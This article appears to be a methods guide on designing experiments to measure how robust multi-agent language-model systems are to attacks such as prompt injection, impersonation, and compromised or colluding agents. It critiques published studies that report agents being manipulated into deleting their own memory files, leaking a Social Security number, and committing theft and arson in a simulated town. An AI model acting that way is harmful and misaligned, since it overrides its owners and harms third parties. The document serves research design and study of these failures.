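# Designing experiments on the robustness of multi-agent language-model systems to attack

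## Multi-agent systems, attacks and causal claims

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of AI agents that divide up a task and coordinate by sending one another messages. Each agent runs on a large language model, a program that generates text. Organisations have started to build these systems for work that spans several jobs or departments, and researchers have started to attack them to find out how much harm a hostile agent, document or user can do. The less a system's results worsen under attack, the more robust it is. Some researchers also claim that a design choice, such as putting one agent in charge of the others, makes a system more or less robust. These causal claims are hard to check because a system may behave differently each time it runs.

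### Agents, teams and runs

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model plus scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to communicate. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a message to another agent. The scaffolding executes it and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there, repeating the loop.

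A hypothetical team of five agents recommends a supplier of laboratory equipment. A planner splits up the job. One worker reads price lists, another checks delivery records, and a third drafts the recommendation. A reviewer checks the draft before it goes out. All five can read and write a shared memory, which here is a file of notes. A run is one execution of the whole team, from an empty notes file to a finished recommendation.

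The builder of this team could change almost every part of it. They could swap the model, rewrite the scaffold, merge two roles, add ten more workers or change the topology, meaning the pattern of who can send messages to whom. If every message passes through the planner, the planner is a coordinator and the team is a hub with spokes. If all five agents write to each other freely, they work as equals. Reid and colleagues add differences that are easier to overlook, such as how often agents communicate, whether they share one goal or hold separate ones, and whether they remember earlier jobs.

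Both topologies have known weaknesses even without an attack. Reid and colleagues point out that agents under a coordinator usually cannot see the whole task, so a coordinator that divides it badly spoils all the work that follows. Agents in a loosely organised group tend to reinforce each other's mistakes. During an attack, a coordinator might stop a bad message before it spreads or might pass it on to every agent, and reasoning alone will not settle which happens more often.

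### Adversarial conditions

An attack can enter a team at several points. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) built around this fact, with 300 adversarial cases and 100 harmless tasks in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. Each team has four agents with named roles, such as the legal team's researcher, case analyst, drafter and compliance checker.

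In all their attacks, Kavathekar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the agents' roles and tools but not the inner workings of the model. Some attacks come in the request itself. A hostile user asks for something the team should not do, or someone falsely claims that the request comes from a person with authority. In other cases the user is honest, but a document or tool result that an agent reads contains misleading instructions. The remaining attacks come from inside the team. A single compromised agent may produce wrong or disruptive output while the others work normally. Colluding agents coordinate towards the attacker's goal, and contradicting agents, which have similar jobs, give conflicting information so that the work stalls or goes wrong.

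These conditions probably test different things. A compromised worker can harm the final recommendation only through what it writes to other agents or does with its own tools, so topology probably matters a good deal. A hostile request arrives as input to the team, so the instructions of whichever agent reads it first may matter more. A team that holds up well against one attack could do badly against the other, so calling a team "robust" means little without naming the attack.

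### Causal effects and random assignment

Suppose the builder of the supplier team wants to know whether a coordinator would protect it against a compromised worker. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out what such a question asks. Start with a unit, written u, which is anything that could receive either of two treatments. Here the unit is one planned run. Let Y(u, coordinator) be the result that this run would have under a coordinator, and Y(u, equals) the result that the same run would have if the agents worked as equals. The causal effect of the coordinator on this run is the difference between them, with all else equal:

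Y(u, coordinator) − Y(u, equals)

An effect in this sense is always relative to another condition. The claim "a coordinator helps" is therefore incomplete until the writer says what the coordinator replaces.

Each run happens once, under one arrangement, so the builder sees only one of the two results. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and illustrates it with a light switch. A person who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on will conclude that the switch turned it on. That person saw only what happened with the switch flicked, and assumed from experience that the lamp would otherwise have stayed dark. This assumption is normally safe. But if the lamp has been flickering on and off for no apparent reason, it might have come on anyway, and one flick is weak evidence that the switch turned it on.

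Holland describes two ways round the problem. The first is to argue that a unit is stable enough for yesterday's result without the treatment to stand in for today's, as people do with an ordinary lamp and scientists do with well-understood equipment. The second is to estimate the average effect over many units. Some units receive one treatment, others receive the other, and the difference between the two averages estimates the average causal effect. In an invented example, if 70 of 100 attacked runs under a coordinator ended in a sound recommendation, against 60 of 100 among equals, the coordinator's estimated effect would be an increase of ten percentage points.

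Each condition that an experiment compares is an arm, and how far the average can be trusted depends on how runs get into the arms. If the builder searched old logs instead of running an experiment, they might find that runs with a coordinator did better under attack, but that engineers had mostly added coordinators to teams with a newer model. The model is then a confounder, because it differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. *Natural Experiments*, an overview of methods in public-health research, explains that analysts can adjust for confounders only so far as the confounders are known and accurately measured.

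Random assignment avoids the need to list every factor that could bias the comparison. A computer assigns each planned run to an arm at random, so the difficulty of the task, the hour of the day and any other feature of the planned run, even one nobody thought to record, can't systematically favour one arm. The arms are balanced only on average, and with few runs they can still differ by chance.

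Random assignment also cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together. In the centralised arrangement that Kavathekar and colleagues describe, a lead agent plans the work, hands out the parts and keeps a record of progress. In their sequential arrangement, the agents take turns in a fixed order without a central plan. If the two differ in robustness, the reason could be the topology (who talks to whom), the plan or the progress record, because every centralised run includes all three. An experiment that compares the two arrangements can therefore support a claim about each arrangement as a whole, but not about topology alone.

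### Why the same system gives different results

A team of language-model agents is much more like the flickering lamp than the ordinary one. The best-known reason is sampling. At each step a model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next moves, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The conversion divides each score by a setting called the temperature, raises the number e to the result, and then divides each value by the total of all four. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order has a probability of 0.637, escalating the case 0.202, asking for clarification 0.142 and denying the request 0.019. The same agent with the same customer would therefore do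 something other than look up the order more than a third of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869.

Commercial services often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from September 2025, describes a test that sent one question about Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

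The answers differ because a server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives very slightly different scores, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. When Thinking Machines substituted routines that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate timing test. People who rent a model from a provider usually cannot make this substitution.

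Fixing the random seed, the starting number from which the software generates its random draws, does not make up for this either. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a seed controls only those draws, so it cannot keep a web page from changing between runs or a database from timing out.

Small differences tend to grow as an agent runs, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model continues. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that repeated runs of single coding agents often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and went on to different solution strategies. In a team, other agents also receive the altered text.

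Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, isolated the growth of small differences by first removing randomness. They ran committees of five agents for 20 rounds on policy questions with three options, using their own hardware and settings controlled tightly enough that exact reruns were identical. Then they varied only the wording or formatting of each question, using 20 versions with the same facts and options: the original, ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes. Across 12 policy scenarios, the committees often reached different final decisions on different versions.

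Two further comparisons suggest that the discussion itself causes part of the damage. When the agents each judged once and independently, their decisions often varied less with the wording. When the researchers cut the number of past arguments agents could see from 15 to three, the runs drifted apart more slowly in all four scenarios tested.

Experimenters can also introduce differences in starting conditions unintentionally. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), simulation runs diverged even at temperature zero. The paper attributes this to each run giving its agents new names and identifiers, which then entered the conversation.

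An investigator can therefore learn very little from comparing one attacked run with one clean run (the same system without the attack), because the two might have differed anyway. Exact replay on one's own hardware does seem to restore Holland's argument from stability, since the investigator can repeat the same start with and without the attack and see both results. But this gives the effect for that start only. If rephrasing a question can change a committee's decision, it may also change what an attack does to the committee, so an investigator who wants to draw conclusions about the system in general still needs many starts.

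### Three kinds of claim

Statements about failures in multi-agent systems tend to conflate three claims: that a failure can occur, how often it occurs, and what causes it.

One run is enough to show that a failure can occur, provided that the record is complete and the failure is what it appears to be. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) nudged the internal calculations of a model in a five-agent committee, mostly at points where two tokens were nearly tied, and followed 15 of the resulting changes to the end of the discussion. The text stayed different in all 15, and in three the committee reached a different final decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai do not report this as a 20% failure rate, because they had selected the cases and followed only nudges that had already changed the text. Their result shows that such a change can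 alter the final decision, at least in committees built on a fairly small model of seven billion parameters.

A claim about how often something happens needs a denominator. The investigator has to say which runs count, choose them by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out, and include the uneventful ones. Reid and colleagues borrow a similar distinction from risk management, between asking "What could happen?" and measuring its likelihood and impact. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues write that harmful group behaviours, including conformity and something like collusion, arise often across repeated trials "rather than as rare or pathological cases". Repeated trials are the right sort of evidence for this claim, but the resulting rate is specific to the tasks, models and rules of those trials and could be quite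 different in a company's purchasing department. Rates under attack are also conditional on an attack taking place, which the experimenter has ensured, so they do not measure how often real attackers will try.

A causal claim needs a comparison, and adding runs to a single arm can't replace it. If the supplier team fails in 30 of 100 attacked runs under a coordinator, that gives a failure rate but not the coordinator's effect on it. The effect is the difference between that rate and the rate at which the same agents would have failed as equals, facing the same attack on the same tasks.

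Causal claims can look like descriptions. Huang and colleagues also write that the failures they study cannot be reduced to individual agents, which implies that interaction makes a difference. The natural test is to compare agents that interact with matching agents that do not. Shimao and colleagues made such a comparison when they had their committee members judge independently. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai made no such comparison, and they state that their results therefore cannot show that the committee amplifies a changed token more than a single agent would.

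## What small observational studies can and cannot show

Many published findings about multi-agent systems come from observational studies, in which researchers set up a few agents, let people or other agents provoke them as they choose, and read the logs afterwards. These studies are good for finding failures that no one had thought to test for, but poor for comparing how well different models or arrangements withstand attack, because the agents being compared usually differ in several ways at once.

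### Six agents and twenty testers

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging channels. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where its owner, other people and other agents could message it.

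In one serious failure, an agent called Ash disabled its own email program to protect a secret that a stranger had told it, but the secret stayed in the mailbox. In another, an agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it. These events show that such failures can occur. Shapira and colleagues write that their goal was "not to statistically estimate failure rates" but to establish that critical vulnerabilities exist.

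A study this small gives only weak evidence about how the models compare. Ash, Jarvis, Flux and Quinn used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The study's timeline labels eight cases as harmful. Kimi agents appear in seven of them and Claude agents in two, with one case involving both.

We can learn very little about the models from this count. All four Kimi agents worked on one owner's Discord server and both Claude agents worked on another's. If one owner wrote more careful instructions, or one server attracted more determined testers, the result would look like a difference between Kimi and Claude. Statistical adjustment can't fix this without some Kimi agents on the second server or some Claude agents on the first.

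The agents also differed in exposure, meaning how often and how hard people attacked them. Testers chose their own targets, and Ash appears in five of the eight harmful cases. Ash may have been the weakest agent or the most popular target. Telling which would require the number of attempts on each agent, but Shapira and colleagues state that "not all unsuccessful attempts were documented". To use invented numbers, if five of 100 attempts on Ash and two of 20 on Doug succeeded, the success rates would be 5% and 10%, so the agent with more recorded failures could well be the more robust one.

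Two cases of impersonation come closest to a direct comparison. On 3 February a researcher emailed Doug and Mira from a personal address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate. On 10 February a tester changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner and opened a new private channel. Ash accepted the false identity and deleted its memory and configuration files when instructed to.

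The attack that Doug and Mira resisted on Claude was quite different from the one that fooled Ash on Kimi, so the results don't show which model is more robust. Doug and Mira received an email from an unfamiliar address, which is easier to doubt than the message Ash received under its owner's name. Ash did spot the false name when the tester tried it in a channel they had already used. Doug and Mira could also compare notes with each other and ask Andy, who replied on Discord that he was still himself. Partway through the study, on 10 February, the researchers upgraded OpenClaw, which fixed a fault in the agents' scheduled jobs. The upgrade probably had nothing to do with Ash's mistake, but the researchers cannot rule it out.

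The testers also varied in persistence. One persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution", a list of rules in an online file that the tester could edit, and then added harmful instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time, but the tester reworded the instruction after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. The attack success rate is therefore about 50% if counted per attempt, or 100% if counted per instruction. An agent that faced only one attempt per instruction would look much safer than Ash even if the two were equally easy to manipulate.

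Researchers can get even the basic facts of an incident wrong at first. They once believed that Ash and Flux were in an endless exchange of messages, and the owner shut Flux down. They later learned that a user had kept the conversation going by stepping in every few messages. They then tried to create a loop deliberately by telling each agent to reply to the other, and the resulting loop lasted about an hour. The second episode is better evidence about loops because the researchers knew what had started it.

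A fair comparison of the two models would have needed only modest changes. Each owner could have run both models from identical configuration files. A computer could have picked at random which agent each tester attacked, and each tester could have had a fixed number of attempts.

### Ten agents in a mixed world

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, controlled much more. They built a simulated town where agents move between buildings, earn credits, vote on proposals and die if they run out of energy. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the agents have tools for all three. The researchers ran five copies of the town, which they call worlds, for 15 days each. Every world had the same ten characters with the same jobs, rules and starting resources. Four of the worlds each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mix of the four models.

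In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 world, all ten agents survived and committed no crimes. In the Gemini 3 Flash world, all ten survived but crimes accumulated throughout. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents were all dead within four days, after widespread violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents also died out, but committed few crimes. In the mixed world, three of the ten agents survived.

Each of these results comes from one run. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration several times, saw the same broad pattern every time, and reported one representative run per world. The agreement across runs supports Holland's argument from stability.

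The strength of this evidence depends on the number of repeats, which the paper does not give. Suppose three Claude worlds all survived and three Grok worlds all died out. If the model made no difference, the three survivors would be equally likely to be any three of the six worlds. There are 20 such combinations, so the probability that all three are Claude worlds is 1/20. With two worlds of each kind, it is 1/6. The differences are so extreme that the models probably do explain much of them, but a reader can't calculate how confident to be without knowing the number of repeats.

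The paper's finer claims rest on the mixed world, where single agents matter a great deal. The table adds up each agent's violations there.

| Agent | Job | Model | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 |
| Horizon | World explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 |
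| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 |
| Genome | Agent scientist | Grok | 0 |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 |

Flora and Mira, which both used Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations (91%). Anchor also used Gemini but committed only three, the same number as Kade, which used Claude. Anchor's low count is hard to explain if the model alone caused the violence, especially since its job description recommends physical confrontation.

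One way to judge the evidence is to keep the ten counts fixed and randomly shuffle the model labels. Three of the ten labels are Gemini, so the probability that both top offenders receive one is 3/10 × 2/9 = 1/15, or about 7%. That figure is appropriate only if someone had singled out Gemini beforehand, because two Grok agents at the top would have looked just as striking. Of the 45 possible pairs of agents, three are both Gemini, three both Grok, one both GPT-5-mini and one both Claude, so the probability that the top two share a model is 8/45, or about 18%.

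The all-Gemini world gave an independent reason to suspect Gemini, since 5.3% of actions there were violations. But the rate in the all-Grok world was 4.6%, so there was almost as much reason to suspect Grok, and the probability that the top two would be a Gemini pair or a Grok pair by chance is 6/45, about 13%. None of these figures is strong evidence. Although there were 237 violations, the comparison between models involves only ten agents, and those agents were also reacting to one another.

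The mixed world also makes it hard to separate the effects of model and job, because each job belongs to one agent with one model. Flora's record could come from Gemini, from a job description that suggests using resources to "destabilize rivals", or from both. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters and the job does not. They cite the risk researcher, which broke the rules in 0.07% of actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed world and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok world. But the Grok agent also had nine Grok neighbours, and no comparison in the study changes one agent's model while keeping its neighbours the same. To make one, the researchers could rerun the mixed world several times and rotate the models among the jobs.

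The system prompt adds a smaller confounder by telling each agent which model it runs on. An agent might partly act out what its training data contained about that model. This line could be removed without weakening the experiment.

The paper's most interesting claim is that agents drift towards the norms of the population around them. The evidence from Claude is that its agents committed no violations in their own world and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. All three were Kade's. On Day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and twice set fire to the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. (The threat is a questionable entry, since the paper's list of counted tools covers only punching, arson and theft.)

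Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude world and 4,122 in the mixed world. If Kade's three violations were spread at random across all these actions, the chance that all three would fall in the mixed world is (4,122 / 5,948)³, or about 33%. If the three are counted as one event because they were part of a single quarrel, the chance is 69%. The other nine agents in the Claude world committed no violations, which makes the contrast somewhat stronger, but the violations in the mixed world still come from one quarrel in one town.

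Another possible explanation besides drift is that Kade was always disposed to retaliate. Nobody burned anything in the Claude world, so Kade never faced the same provocation there, and an agent with that disposition would leave the same record without any change in its norms. The researchers could test this by scripting the same fires in an all-Claude world, since the platform can already simulate a single rogue agent. If Kade still stole from the arsonist there, its neighbours' norms would not be needed to explain the theft.

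The evidence of drift in the other direction has similar problems. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of actions in their own world but only 0.4% in the mixed one, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that a "low-violation majority" restrained them. Later in the section they call the same population a "high-violation majority", which makes the theory hard to contradict. The comparison also covers only three jobs in the mixed world but all ten in the Grok world.

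The limitations section is more careful than the rest of the paper. It presents these observations as illustrations "rather than as causal claims about the underlying models". Elsewhere, though, the paper describes a controlled study "varying only the underlying foundation model", and it concludes from Kade's case that a model with a clean record among cooperative agents "will produce retaliatory violations" among other kinds of agents, when the evidence supports only the weaker claim that such a model can.

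### One run at each setting

A study with too few runs can also produce a convincing curve. The Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology holds that performance peaks under moderate stress. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, looked for the same pattern in a survival game with 16 agents, all on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents had to give up a fixed amount of food every turn, called upkeep, or die. In the main experiment, two runs at an upkeep of 2 produced 11 and 12 trades between agents, and single runs at 4, 5, 6 and 7 produced 12, 29, 16 and 8. Pasichnyk presents the peak at 5 as the first empirical demonstration of the curve in multi-agent language-model systems.

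If upkeep had no effect, the highest of these six runs would still fall at one of the three middle settings half the time. Pasichnyk acknowledges that single runs allow no test of significance, but takes the similar results at upkeep 2 as a sign of low variation between runs. However, the paper's appendix suggests that variation is high. Three earlier runs with the same upkeep and number of resource sites produced 0, 4 and 37 trades, a wider range than the whole curve covers. These runs are not exact repeats, because they used an earlier version of the game and not all had the same length or random seed.

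The shape also depends on whether attempts to trade are counted in total or as a share of all actions. The game at upkeep 7 ended after 20 turns because the agents died, which left little time to trade. As a share of all actions, attempts to trade were most common at upkeep 7 (9.5%, compared with 8.4% at upkeep 5).

### What repeated runs in a log can add

Logs are more useful when they contain several attempts by the same system at the same task. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used public records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. The records included all three runs for 2,286 pairs of a model and a task. The model succeeded every time in 286 pairs, failed every time in 1,485, and had both successes and failures in the remaining 515. Lee compared the successes with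 the failures within those 515 pairs. The runs involved single agents, but the same method would work for teams.

Lee wanted to know whether agents fail because they stray from the usual way of solving a task. For each task, Lee defined the canonical tools as those used in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the model being scored so that its own behavior did not affect the standard. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the canonical set, divided by the number of different tools in the two sets combined. For example, one task has three canonical tools, which fetch a data file, write a new file and declare the job finished. A run that used the first of these and one tool outside the set would share one tool out of four and score 0.25.

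In the 488 mixed pairs with enough data, successful runs scored an average of 0.060 higher than failed ones (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with a chance of success about five percentage points higher.

Comparing runs within a model-task pair removes two large confounders, model ability and task difficulty. A strong model may choose sensible tools and also succeed more often for unrelated reasons, and an easy task may have an obvious set of tools. Across the whole log, either confounder would link adherence to success even if adherence had no effect.

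Comparing a system's successful and failed runs can't show the effect of anything that stayed the same across those runs. For example, if a supplier team always works under a coordinator, its runs might show which steps tend to precede a bad recommendation, but not how the same agents would have done as equals.

The comparison also doesn't control for anything that varies from run to run. Lee argues that the differences within a pair come from random sampling, which is unrelated to whether a run was going to succeed, so the log works like a natural experiment. But the tools aren't assigned at random, because by the middle of a run the agent's choice of tool depends on everything that has happened so far. Suppose a web page fails to load at step three. The agent tries several unusual tools to find the missing data, which lowers its adherence, and then fails because it never finds the data.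 The failed page load caused both the deviation and the failure, and an agent that had stuck to the canonical tools would have failed as well.

Some of Lee's results are consistent with failure causing low adherence. The gap in adherence between successful and failed runs was statistically indistinguishable from zero through the first half of a run, just detectable at three quarters and clear only at the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift that leads to failure, but the same pattern would appear if runs went wrong for some other reason and the agents then tried one tool after another. In one of Lee's examples, a successful run and a failed run made the same first five choices. The successful run finished at step six, while the failed run tried a different tool and then made 32 more calls outside the canonical set. The choice at step six may have mattered, but many of the later calls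 look more like a result of failure than its cause.

Lee also found that runs that deviated early had lower adherence even before their first deviation, so something had apparently set them apart by then, but it can't be identified from the log. Lee writes in the abstract, "We establish this causally", but concedes in the limitations section that an unobserved feature of each run might cause both higher adherence and success.

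The practical recommendation has the same weakness. Lee proposes a monitor that checks runs three quarters of the way through and restarts the third with the lowest adherence, and estimates that their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has run this monitor, and the estimate depends on restarted runs reaching the adherence of successful ones and on success following from that. Some of the benefit might come just from trying again. Across the 515 mixed pairs, 763 of 1,545 runs (49%) succeeded. If the flagged runs came from typical pairs, restarting them could produce about half of the predicted gain with no improvement in adherence.

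### Changing one step and replaying

An experimenter can separate the deviation from the mishap by changing the deviation alone. Lee suggests copying a run at the three-quarter point, letting one copy continue and pushing the other back towards the canonical tools. To test the effect of a first wrong turn, the copy should come earlier, just before the agent makes its first non-canonical call:

1. Select the step by a fixed rule, such as the first non-canonical call in every run, including runs that later succeeded. If the experimenter picked only failed runs, new continuations would look better simply because some of them would succeed by luck.
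2. Save everything that could affect what happens next. For a single agent this means its conversation, files and tools. For a team it also includes every agent's memory and any messages still on their way.
3. Continue some copies with the original call and others with a canonical call in its place.
4. Repeat both versions several times and compare the success rates.

Suppose an experimenter saves 50 such points and runs ten continuations of each version from every point. If 200 of the 500 original continuations succeed and 205 of the 500 corrected ones do, the deviation was probably little more than a symptom. If 300 of the corrected ones succeed, the choice of tool affected the outcome. The web page failed before the copies separated, so both versions share that failure and it can't explain the difference between them.

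The answer applies only to this correction at this step, and other ways of raising adherence might work better or worse. A prompt that nudges the agent towards canonical tools also interrupts it and adds text. Shimao and colleagues found that rewording a question could by itself change a committee's decision, so the unmodified copies should receive a neutral message of similar length.

Replay needs an environment that the experimenter can restore. Toolathlon runs in containers, sealed software environments that can be copied and reset. The testers in *Agents of Chaos* could not have restored a live chat server to an earlier state or made people forget what they had read. *Emergence World* is somewhere in between. It uses live weather, news and internet access, but Akkil and colleagues note that an experimenter can switch these off. With suitable saved states, an experimenter could return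 to the moment before Flora first burned down Kade's home and run the town forward many times with the fire and many times without it. This would show whether the fires led to Kade's thefts, at least from that point in that town's history.

### Confounds and how to remove them

The table lists the confounders and related design faults in these four studies and how to recognise them in other papers.

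| Problem | How it shows in a paper | Design step that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model tied to owner or server | Each model appears under only one owner or on one machine | Run every model under every owner, from the same configuration files |
| Unequal exposure | Testers choose their targets, or the paper gives no number of attempts per agent | Assign targets at random and record every attempt |
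| Unequal persistence | Attackers reword a request until it works | Fix the number of attempts and the rules for rewording in advance |
| Software changes during the study | The methods section mentions an upgrade, or gives no version numbers | Freeze the versions, or run all arms in equal numbers under each version |
| Model tied to job | Each job in a mixed team has one agent and one model | Rotate models among jobs across repeated runs |
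| Model tied to neighbours | An agent's model and the rest of its team change together | Change one agent's model and keep the others the same |
| Model name in the prompt | The published prompt tells the agent which model it runs on | Remove the name |
| Unequal provocation | The agents under comparison faced different attacks or injuries | Script the same event in every arm |
| Chance differences between runs | One run per setting, or one "representative" run | Run each setting several times and report every run |
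| Runs of different lengths | The paper compares totals although some runs ended early | Choose the outcome and the time window before the first run |
| Early mishap within a run | The analyst sorts finished runs into successes and failures and looks for differences | Save the state before the suspected step, change only that step and replay both versions |

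## Turning a robustness claim into a measurable contrast

A study can avoid all of these confounders and still answer a different question from the one in its title. "A coordinator makes the supplier team more robust" could mean that the team gets more recommendations right during an attack, or that the attack does less damage than it would without a coordinator. A coordinator can improve one of these without improving the other, so the designer has to choose between them before building anything. Statisticians use the term estimand for the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. The article *What Is Your Estimand?* asks researchers to state it "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". For the supplier team, this means describing it in terms of runs and recommendations, so that a reader can understand it without knowing how the analyst will process the data.

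### Writing the estimand

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) takes a template from ICH E9(R1), a guideline for clinical trials. The guideline requires a study to name its population, treatment, outcome and the summary that turns many outcomes into one number. It also requires a rule for intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and complicate the outcome. Examples include a patient stopping the drug, or an agent running out of its token budget or losing its connection to a server.

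The table applies this template to an invented experiment on the supplier team. It also states the comparison, the attack and the time window.

| Item | Choice for the supplier team |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Purchasing requests from a fixed collection in which the designer knows which suppliers are acceptable |
| Model | One version of one model, used by all five agents |
| Treatment | The planner acts as coordinator, and every message and note passes through it |
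| Comparison | The same five agents work as equals and write to each other freely |
| Attack | The worker who checks delivery records is compromised and promotes an unacceptable supplier |
| Outcome | Success means that the team recommends an acceptable supplier |
| Time window | From an empty notes file to the recommendation, or to the 200th model call |
| Intercurrent events | A run that reaches the call limit counts as a failure; a run that loses its server starts again |
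| Scale | Percentage points, with every task weighted equally |

Some of these choices could change the result, even though they look minor. A coordinator that relays every message will probably reach the call limit more often, so dropping unfinished runs would make it look better than it is. The time window excludes any harm that a false note does to the next job, which matters if the real team keeps its notes between jobs.

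The choice of compromised agent matters even more. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) built teams from five copies of one model and gave them yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. They then replaced some agents' answers with sexist ones. In one arrangement, a star, a central agent consults four others and makes the final decision. With the model Qwen3-8B, biased answers from one to three of the outer agents almost never changed that decision. When the central agent started with a biased answer, about 27% of the outer agents' decisions changed, along with about 22% of its own final decisions. A coordinator may therefore protect a team from a compromised worker but leave it vulnerable if the coordinator is compromised. The invented experiment compromises only a worker, so it can't support any claim about a compromised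 coordinator.

### Robustness as a difference of differences

Suppose the experiment gives these success rates. We treat them as exact for now, although estimating a contrast of four rates takes more runs than estimating a contrast of two.

| Arrangement | Clean | Attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Coordinator | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

Robustness depends on the loss, which is the clean rate minus the attacked rate, so measuring it takes two rates for each arrangement. To compare two arrangements, we subtract one loss from the other:

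(90 − 60) − (85 − 70) = 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points

This is a difference of differences. The attack lowers the performance of the team of equals by 15 points more than it lowers that of the team with a coordinator, so the coordinator makes the team more robust on this scale.

Comparing only the attacked rates gives 70 − 60 = 10 points. This is five points below the 15-point figure because the coordinator lowers the success rate by five points when nobody is attacking. The 10-point figure is the right one for a builder who expects an attack on every job and wants the arrangement that gets more jobs right, while the 15-point figure is better for a researcher who wants to know whether coordinators limit damage. Suppose the clean rates had been 90% for the equals and 100% under the coordinator. The attacked contrast would still be 10 points, but both teams would lose 30 points under attack,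 so the coordinator would improve the team's success rate without making it more robust.

Most builders expect attacks on only some jobs, so they need all four rates. If a share p of jobs is attacked, the equals succeed in 90 − 30p per cent of jobs and the coordinated team in 85 − 15p per cent. The two are level when p is one third, and below that the equals succeed more often, even though they are less robust. This comparison assumes that all failures are equally bad. If a failure under attack is ten times as bad as an ordinary one, the coordinated team is the better choice once more than one job in 21 is attacked.

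Some published studies compare losses. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), which used models that are now old, reports that faulty agents reduced accuracy by 5.51 in hierarchical teams and 10.54 in flat ones, a difference of about five. *TopoDIM* (2026) reports that corrupting one agent with a hostile prompt led to a loss of 0.3 points in its own system and 1.2 in a debate system. Comparing the two losses is the right approach, but they differ by only 0.9 points, or nine problems in a thousand, and the two systems differ in more than their topology.

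Composite scores are harder to interpret. Kavathekar and colleagues rank systems by an Effective Robustness Score, which works out to the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower value) of a safety score under attack and the completion rate on harmless tasks. A system can therefore raise its score just by getting better at harmless tasks. With Mixtral 8x7B, switching from a central orchestrator to agents taking turns reduced safety from 28.0 to 18.9, but completion of harmless tasks rose from 29.6 to 68.9, so the robustness score rose slightly, from 28.8 to 29.7. The score may be useful for choosing a product, but it doesn't measure how much damage an attack does.

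### How the scale can reverse a ranking

A loss can be measured in percentage points or as a share of the score before the attack. If an attack takes one system from 90% to 80% and another from 60% to 52%, the first loses more percentage points (10 versus 8), but the second loses a larger share of its original score (about 13% versus 11%).

| Fall | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
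| 90% to 80% | 10 points | 11.1% | 0.44 |
| 60% to 52% | 8 points | 13.3% | 0.72 |

The relative drop is the share of its successes that a system loses under attack. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% success rate gives odds of nine to one and 80% gives four to one. The odds ratio is the odds under attack divided by the odds without it, here 4/9 = 0.44, and a ratio closer to one means less harm. The second system is more robust when measured by percentage-point drop or odds ratio, but the first is more robust when measured by relative drop.

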